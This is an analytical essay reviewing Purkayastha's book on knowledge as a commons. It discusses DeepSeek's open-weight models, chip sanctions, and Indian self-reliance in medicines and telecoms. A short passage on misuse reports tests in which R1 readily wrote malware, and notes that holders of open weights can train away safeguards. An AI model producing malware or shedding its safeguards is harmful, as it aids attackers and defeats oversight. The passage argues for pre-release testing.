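The prediction about competitors has held up fairly well. Sinha (2025) writes in *AI Bubble* that by November 2025 Chinese companies had produced several models that came close to the American ones at about a tenth of the cost. OpenAI released open-weight models of its own in August 2025. But OpenAI is not a newcomer, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot were already building models when DeepSeek released R1.

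The effect of sanctions is harder to judge. DeepSeek's success with the H800 is weak evidence about strict export controls, because Nvidia designed that chip to get around the first American rules, of October 2022, and the US government banned its sale to China a year later. DeepSeek named access to chips as its main constraint. On the other hand, Kotasthane (2026), in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, finds that the controls have had diminishing returns, and Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, argues that they pushed China into building its own AI industry. Chinese companies have built good models despite the controls, but they might have got further without them.

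Purkayastha returned to the subject that autumn in *The US-China Trade War* (2025), an article on chips and rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. He described how China answered a new round of American chip controls by restricting its own exports. He also wrote that the US had responded with a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. President Trump announced one, but the two governments reached a truce before it took effect. A government can withhold metals and chips far more easily than a published method, which is one reason sanctions work better on hardware than on knowledge.

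Another remark in the DeepSeek article looks dated. Purkayastha wrote that chatbots had already absorbed nearly everything on the internet and could produce few new insights. In July 2025 reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers set new problems each year. Purkayastha had made an exception for reasoning models, which presumably covers these, but companies now build their chatbots on reasoning models, so the distinction is no longer much use for judging chatbots.

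### Nilekani's advice to India

Purkayastha also cited DeepSeek in arguing against Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the Indian software company Infosys. By Purkayastha's account, Nilekani wanted India to use basic AI models rather than build them, "ceding the tech baton completely to the US". Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI company Perplexity, had objected to the same advice. Purkayastha thought events had also shown it to be wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called it "totally hopeless" for a small team with little money to compete, and DeepSeek had just done so.

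This is a little unfair to Nilekani, who said in October 2024 that India should leave the biggest models to Silicon Valley but use those models to create data and train small models of its own. He was arguing about priorities, since a country with limited money might do more good with a program that answers farmers' questions in Marathi than with another general-purpose model.

DeepSeek's success weakens one premise of that case, that only giants can afford to build a basic model. But its licence strengthens the conclusion, because a country that can download a good model for free has less reason to build one and no longer has to depend on an American supplier. On 30 January 2025, India's technology minister announced plans for an Indian model. He also said that India would host DeepSeek's model on its own servers, as Lingua Sinica's *Leapfrogging to Autocratic AI* reported. The choice between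 building and downloading depends on whether a downloaded model gives its users enough control.

### Do downloadable weights make a commons?

A model's weights are non-rival, and DeepSeek can't recall the copies people already have. Engineers can also retrain the model for a new purpose and publish the result. An open-weight model therefore looks like part of the knowledge commons.

But the MIT licence is not copyleft. It lets a company download R1, improve it and sell the improved version as a closed product. The original stays free, but the company can enclose its improvements, which the GPL was designed to prevent.

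DeepSeek also withheld its training data and much of its training code. Purkayastha says that people can "reproduce" the models from what the company published, but this is only loosely true. Within days of R1's release, the AI company Hugging Face started a project, Open-R1, to reconstruct the missing parts. The published reports were detailed enough to make the attempt worthwhile, but too incomplete to reproduce the models from them alone.

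Running the model is also expensive. V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight 80-gigabyte H800 chips. A university in Delhi might afford a bigger machine, but a village school could not. In *Dismantling AI capitalism*, Verdegem (2022) argues that a commons for AI has to include data, computing power and trained people, with public investment in all of them. He points to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit that promised to share its research and came under the influence of corporate investors. Kostakis and Tympas also call for public funding, democratic control and social ownership in addition to open models.

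A defender of open weights can answer that this standard is too strict, since a medicine's formula is still free even if a clinic has to buy the ingredients. DeepSeek also released much smaller versions of R1, some of which run on a laptop. Kostakis and Tympas themselves argue that small, specialised models can often do the work of large ones. Their best example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, which collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days and trained a Māori language model on its own hardware.

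The answer succeeds on use but fails by the standard in Purkayastha's earlier essay, where he said that the commons should change how people produce knowledge as well as who may use it. Thousands of people outside any one company helped write Linux, whereas DeepSeek's staff made R1 by themselves and released it to the public when it was finished. The company decides whether there is a next version and whether it is open.

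Opening the data as well would raise a problem that the book's main argument does not cover. Te Hiku Media wrote a licence to withhold its recordings from anyone who would use them against the community. Purkayastha allows for this with traditional knowledge, which he calls the common property of a group and not public domain. Personal data seems closer to that case than to the law of gravitation, because the owner of a medical record may be worse off when strangers read it, even though the record is non-rival too.

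### Sharing what nobody can recall

Purkayastha doesn't discuss misuse in the DeepSeek article, and the book's argument does little to address it. Knowledge can be non-rival and still be harmful to share, as with instructions for writing a computer virus.

Mok reports tests by the security firm Enkrypt AI in which R1 was four times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to write malware and other insecure code. A company that finds such a fault in a closed model can correct it for all users at once. With an open model, people can keep using the faulty copy, and anyone who wants to misuse it can train away any safeguards. Governments can't do much either. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* said that it was impossible to ban models already online, which Purkayastha would count as a strength.

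One argument for sharing AI models is that keeping the weights secret lets the owner and its government choose how a model is used, and those uses can still be harmful. According to Sinha's 2026 article, the US Department of Defense finalised contracts in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use AI on classified military networks. Outsiders can also study an open model more easily for bias and other faults, which is what Purkayastha wanted from auditable algorithms.

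A developer can try to keep the benefits of openness and remove the danger before release, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of the training data. But a model that is good at programming in general may work out much of the omitted material, and anyone who has the weights can train it on the rest.

That risk doesn't justify keeping every model closed, because most models add little to what a criminal could already do, and a translation model like Te Hiku Media's adds nothing. The sensible rule is to share models by default but test the most capable ones before release, since a release can't be undone. Purkayastha's article on algorithms mentions proposals for an American safety board to hold algorithms to account. A similar public body could also run these tests, so that a company couldn't use safety as an excuse to protect its monopoly. But that body would need the power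 to block a release, and Purkayastha would have to add an exception to allow this, because no owner may withhold the commons he describes.

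## Self-reliance as the remedy, and how reviewers judged the book

Abolishing a drug patent is not enough if nobody in the country knows how to make the drug, so Purkayastha also wants the Indian state to build the country's own capacity to develop technology. He wants ordinary people to have a say in research too. In a passage Athreya quotes in Frontline, he writes that scientists should organise to make decisions about science more democratic, and that this must go "hand in hand" with a movement to bring science to the people.

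### What self-reliance means

Self-reliance is the policy of building a country's own capacity to develop technology instead of buying it from abroad. In a chapter on the subject, Scroll's reviewer reports, Purkayastha compares the Netherlands with Saudi Arabia, whose economy is similar in size. A Dutch company makes the world's most advanced chip-making machines, while Saudi Arabia exports oil and gas and has to import the advanced equipment for doing so. Purkayastha counts only the Netherlands as a developed economy, because he looks at how much technical knowledge a country has, whether its industry uses that knowledge, and whether the country owns it.

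Even the Dutch could not build the machine alone, since the company, ASML, gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and its light source from a subsidiary in California. Purkayastha's more recent definition allows for this. Paul (2025), in *Neo-Colonialism and the New Tech Wars*, reported a talk in which he said that self-reliance does not mean making everything at home. A country needs some technologies of its own, "which then you can exchange for other technologies". His model was China, which he credited with "99.9% control" over the production of high-efficiency magnets for electric motors. (Most estimates are nearer 90 per cent.)

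This definition is hard to reconcile with a commons. A technology is useful for bargaining only if its owner can refuse to share it, but no one may withhold knowledge in a commons. China, for example, banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets in December 2023. Purkayastha could reply that a poor country has to bargain with what it has until rich countries share too, but that is a reason to postpone the commons.

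### Turbines, fertiliser and medicines

Purkayastha draws on India's power, fertiliser, medicine and telecoms industries. India needed power stations and fertiliser plants after independence, and most of the companies that could design them were in rich countries that were reluctant to share the technology. If India bought a finished fertiliser plant from a foreign contractor, it had to go back to the contractor for the next one, whereas Indian engineers who had taken part in the design could build the next one themselves.

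Athreya notes that the socialist countries were much readier to share. Soviet and Czechoslovak engineers helped India set up state factories for turbines and generators, though their governments had Cold War reasons for helping. The results were mixed, and a United Nations University study covering power equipment and fertiliser found that technical capability varied across Indian industries and depended on several factors, including government policy.

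Medicines are his strongest case. In *The Untold Story of the Left in Indian Science*, an article that shares its title with the book's eighth chapter, Purkayastha writes that when the British left, their companies made the active ingredients in Britain and only packaged the drugs in India. The state then founded two drug companies with Soviet and World Health Organization help, and public laboratories worked on the chemistry. The 1970 patent law allowed Indian firms to use what they had learned. Many other poor countries also refused to patent medicines in those years, but few ended up with a company like Cipla. Chaudhuri (2013), in *Manufacturing Trade Deficit and Industrial Policy in India*, also credits the earlier planning. He argues that industries such as pharmaceuticals, not the market reforms, explain why India's trade balance in manufactures improved for a decade after 1991.

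### Opening the telephone network

In telecoms, India started to build the same kind of capacity and then let it lapse. The state was slow to extend analogue telephone service across such a large country, and digital technology overtook the effort. In the 1980s a public laboratory, the Centre for Development of Telematics, developed the technology for a national network of long-distance phone booths. Many private businesses used the technology commercially, according to RUPE's *The Real Issues Underlying the Ever-Deepening Crisis of BSNL*, a history of the state telephone company by an Indian research group.

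The government let private operators in during the 1990s, partly on American advice. In Crane's summary, Purkayastha complains that the state lost both the profits it could have reinvested and the chance to improve its own skills. American companies did not gain much either. India came to depend mostly on Chinese and Korean companies, whose governments had ignored the same advice.

The Indian investors did little to replace the lost capacity. In *Indian Telecom's Spectacular Rise and the Nature of Monopoly Capital in India*, Varman counts almost 30 large groups that entered the industry over 25 years, nearly all of which left. He describes the early ones as middlemen who collected licences and sold them on. The businessman B. K. Modi, for example, held 51 per cent of a mobile company through a holding company, then sold 49 per cent of the holding company to the American insurer AIG. This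 cut his effective stake in the mobile company to about 26 per cent (51 per cent of 51 per cent), although on paper an Indian firm still had the majority. China's telecoms industry was perhaps less developed than India's in the 1980s, but Varman finds it far ahead now in know-how and manufacturing.

Phone users did well. By Varman's own figures, the price of a gigabyte of mobile data fell from nearly 270 rupees in 2014 to 12 rupees in 2018, and mobile phones have reached more than 88 per cent of the population. The state's record in reaching villages is worse. It put Wi-Fi hotspots in 100,000 village council areas, but only 766 of those areas had a working one, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*. If the test of a commons is how many people can use a technology, the private operators did better than the state. Purkayastha's case depends on what India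 pays later, when it has to import each new generation of equipment. India now exports smartphones worth about $24 billion a year, but PRS Legislative Research still lists limited component manufacturing as a weakness, and imports of telecom instruments rose 21 per cent in 2024-25.

### The comparison with Pakistan

India and Pakistan both became independent from Britain in 1947, so Purkayastha uses Pakistan to show what happens without self-reliance. In Crane's summary, Indian politicians pushed their elite to build up the country, however imperfectly, while Pakistan's elite let the United States advise them on everything. Purkayastha takes part of this from *Technology Acquisition in Pakistan*, by the Pakistani engineer Ghulam Kibriya (also spelled Kibria), which Purkayastha reviews in his ninth chapter.

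Kibriya himself blamed Pakistan's privileged classes, who he thought had squandered the country's early lead over China and Korea, according to Dawn's 2018 obituary, *Ghulam Kibria*. He put his faith in mistris, the country's skilled artisans. One of them offered to build a lathe for a tractor manufacturer at a tenth of a foreign bidder's price, and the British owner of the trademark approved the result. The artisan already had the skill and only needed a customer who would trust him, which a state turbine factory would not have given him.

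The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Pakistan's income per head stayed above India's until the 2000s. American advice therefore did not leave Pakistanis poorer than Indians during the decades of Indian self-reliance. India pulled ahead after it opened its economy in 1991. Supporters of the reforms would credit them for this, while Purkayastha thinks India's elites have been living off what earlier generations built. His explanation fits the drug industry, but the reforms better explain the spread of mobile phones.

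### Foreign owners or Indian ones

Flores thinks Purkayastha ends up with the policy of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, in which the state protects Indian companies until they can compete abroad as Japanese and South Korean companies do. On this reading, the remedy could replace foreign owners with domestic ones, and a patient who can't afford a drug is no better off if the patent belongs to a company in Mumbai. Purkayastha's chapter on self-reliance gives this worry some support because, according to the Scroll reviewer, he says that a country must own its intellectual property.

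Purkayastha's best answer is that a country without its own capacity can't use shared knowledge. Moderna's promise not to enforce its Covid patents helped nobody who lacked the equipment and know-how to make the vaccine. India's drug makers could take advantage of a weaker patent law because the state had spent two decades building that capacity. Capacity is necessary for a commons but does not create one. Many who benefited from the state's drug companies went into private business. Anji Reddy, for example, worked at a state drug company before he founded Dr Reddy's Laboratories, which now holds patents of its own.

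Protection may not even produce the capacity. In NewsClick's *Idea of Self-reliance in Science and Tech has Lost Focus*, a member of the Delhi Science Forum admits that many state-owned heavy industries were stagnating by the 1970s. Private makers of cars and scooters sold outdated models for decades, because in a protected market they had no need to do research. South Korea protected its companies too, but it tied its support to exports, so they had to satisfy foreign customers. Purkayastha also recognises that firms in a protected market tend to import technology. In his 2025 talk he blamed private ownership, saying "Capitalists do not develop technology." That is a fair description of the scooter makers, but Samsung is also a private company and did develop technology.

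Others in his movement have seen the danger of domestic owners. A draft by the All India People's Science Network, AIPSN (2022), calls for reining in national as well as global capital, to stop both from extracting rents. In the book, Purkayastha also objects to governments that copy the Bayh-Dole Act. The Indian government introduced such a bill in 2008 but later dropped it.

An industrial policy can therefore create a commons only if the state attaches conditions to its help. It could require every company that takes public money to license the resulting inventions to any producer for a royalty, as Purkayastha proposes for inventors in general. The phone booths came fairly close to this, because a public laboratory developed the technology and many businesses used it. Without such a condition, India would gain jobs, skills and tax revenue, but domestic companies would still monopolize the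 technology.

Flores sees a political choice behind this. Communist parties in poorer countries can ally with local capitalists against foreign ones, or they can lead a weaker coalition against both. He thinks Purkayastha has chosen the alliance, and calls that a respectable opinion. The alliance makes the condition harder to impose, because the allies are the companies that would have to share their inventions.

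### Who decides what scientists study

Flores considers the book weakest on democratic control. He accuses Purkayastha of looking back to a golden age of public science after the Second World War, as if it were over. He points out that governments still fund research and that scientists still help decide, through open calls and peer review, who gets the money. He finds no ideas in the book for making this more democratic.

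In the extract from the book that The Wire published, Purkayastha describes something like a golden age, when universities were "relatively autonomous of both state and market". This is too kind to American universities, which took a great deal of military money in the post-war decades. He makes a better point when he says that governments have squeezed budgets, especially in developing countries. Even a fair funding panel can't make up for a small budget, and India spends about 0.6 per cent of its national income on research, compared with more than 2.5 per cent in China.

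But neither more money nor autonomy would make the decisions democratic, since autonomy leaves them to scientists. Purkayastha knows that state control has problems too. In his article on the Left in Indian science, he recalls that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had settled in India, told Nehru to rename the state research council the "Centre for Suppression of Independent Research". The article also describes an association of scientific workers, with Nehru as its first president in 1947. Such an association can give scientists, but no one else, a voice against officials.

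The people's science movement, the Indian voluntary groups that spread scientific knowledge and campaign for its public use, could have supplied the missing proposal, but Flores finds as little detail about it in the book as about free software. The movement's best-known group, the Kerala Sastra Sahitya Parishad, studied a state plan to dam the Silent Valley in the late 1970s and argued that Kerala could get its electricity in other ways. The government abandoned the dam in 1983. Outsiders can also help choose which research to fund, as patients have done since the 1990s as voting members of review panels for the US Department of Defense's breast cancer research programme. In both cases the public helped decide what was worth doing but did not interfere with the scientific results, a limit that Lysenko's backers ignored.

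### The verdicts

The warmest reviews appeared in India. Athreya finds the argument for the commons convincing and calls the Covid chapter a "devastating critique" of the drug companies and the governments that backed them. The Wire's reviewer also agrees with Purkayastha, and concludes from the book that scientific institutions need to be democratised and large-scale research made cooperative. In The Book Review, Toolika Wadhwa calls the book's subject, the meeting of science with society and commerce, important but often ignored.

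Scroll's reviewer calls the book "beautifully written and well-organised" and a good example of Marxist science applied to history. But the reviewer also says science will never transcend class relations, which is close to the attitude Purkayastha warns against when he discusses "bourgeois" science.

Crane disagrees about the organisation. He calls the book a "mixed bag" that is broader but less focused and less deep than its title suggests. He would have cut some long sections, and he doubts some of the examples from European history. He prefers the second half, especially the history of the Left in Indian science, and suspects that many readers would rather dip in and out. Flores also values that history, along with the essays on how science and technology differ, but concludes that many people won't find fresh ideas in the book.

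All these reviews come from Indian publications or from the left abroad. Athreya and Scroll's reviewer both noted that Purkayastha was in jail when they wrote, and Scroll's reviewer urged people to read the book as a protest. *The Specter of 'Knowledge as Commons'* (Popowich, 2024), an article about the arrest, ran in Monthly Review, the magazine linked to the book's American publisher. It is hard to tell how much of the praise for the book is solidarity with its author.

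Academic journals and defenders of patents seem to have taken little notice of the book, so its main economic claim has gone largely unchallenged. The Wire's reviewer says there is little evidence that innovation needs patents, and Athreya calls that idea a myth. Neither discusses how a company would recover the cost of developing a drug that anyone could copy, nor do Crane and Flores. None of the reviewers discusses AI, although Flores begins with Big Tech and Crane with the crisis of the "information age".
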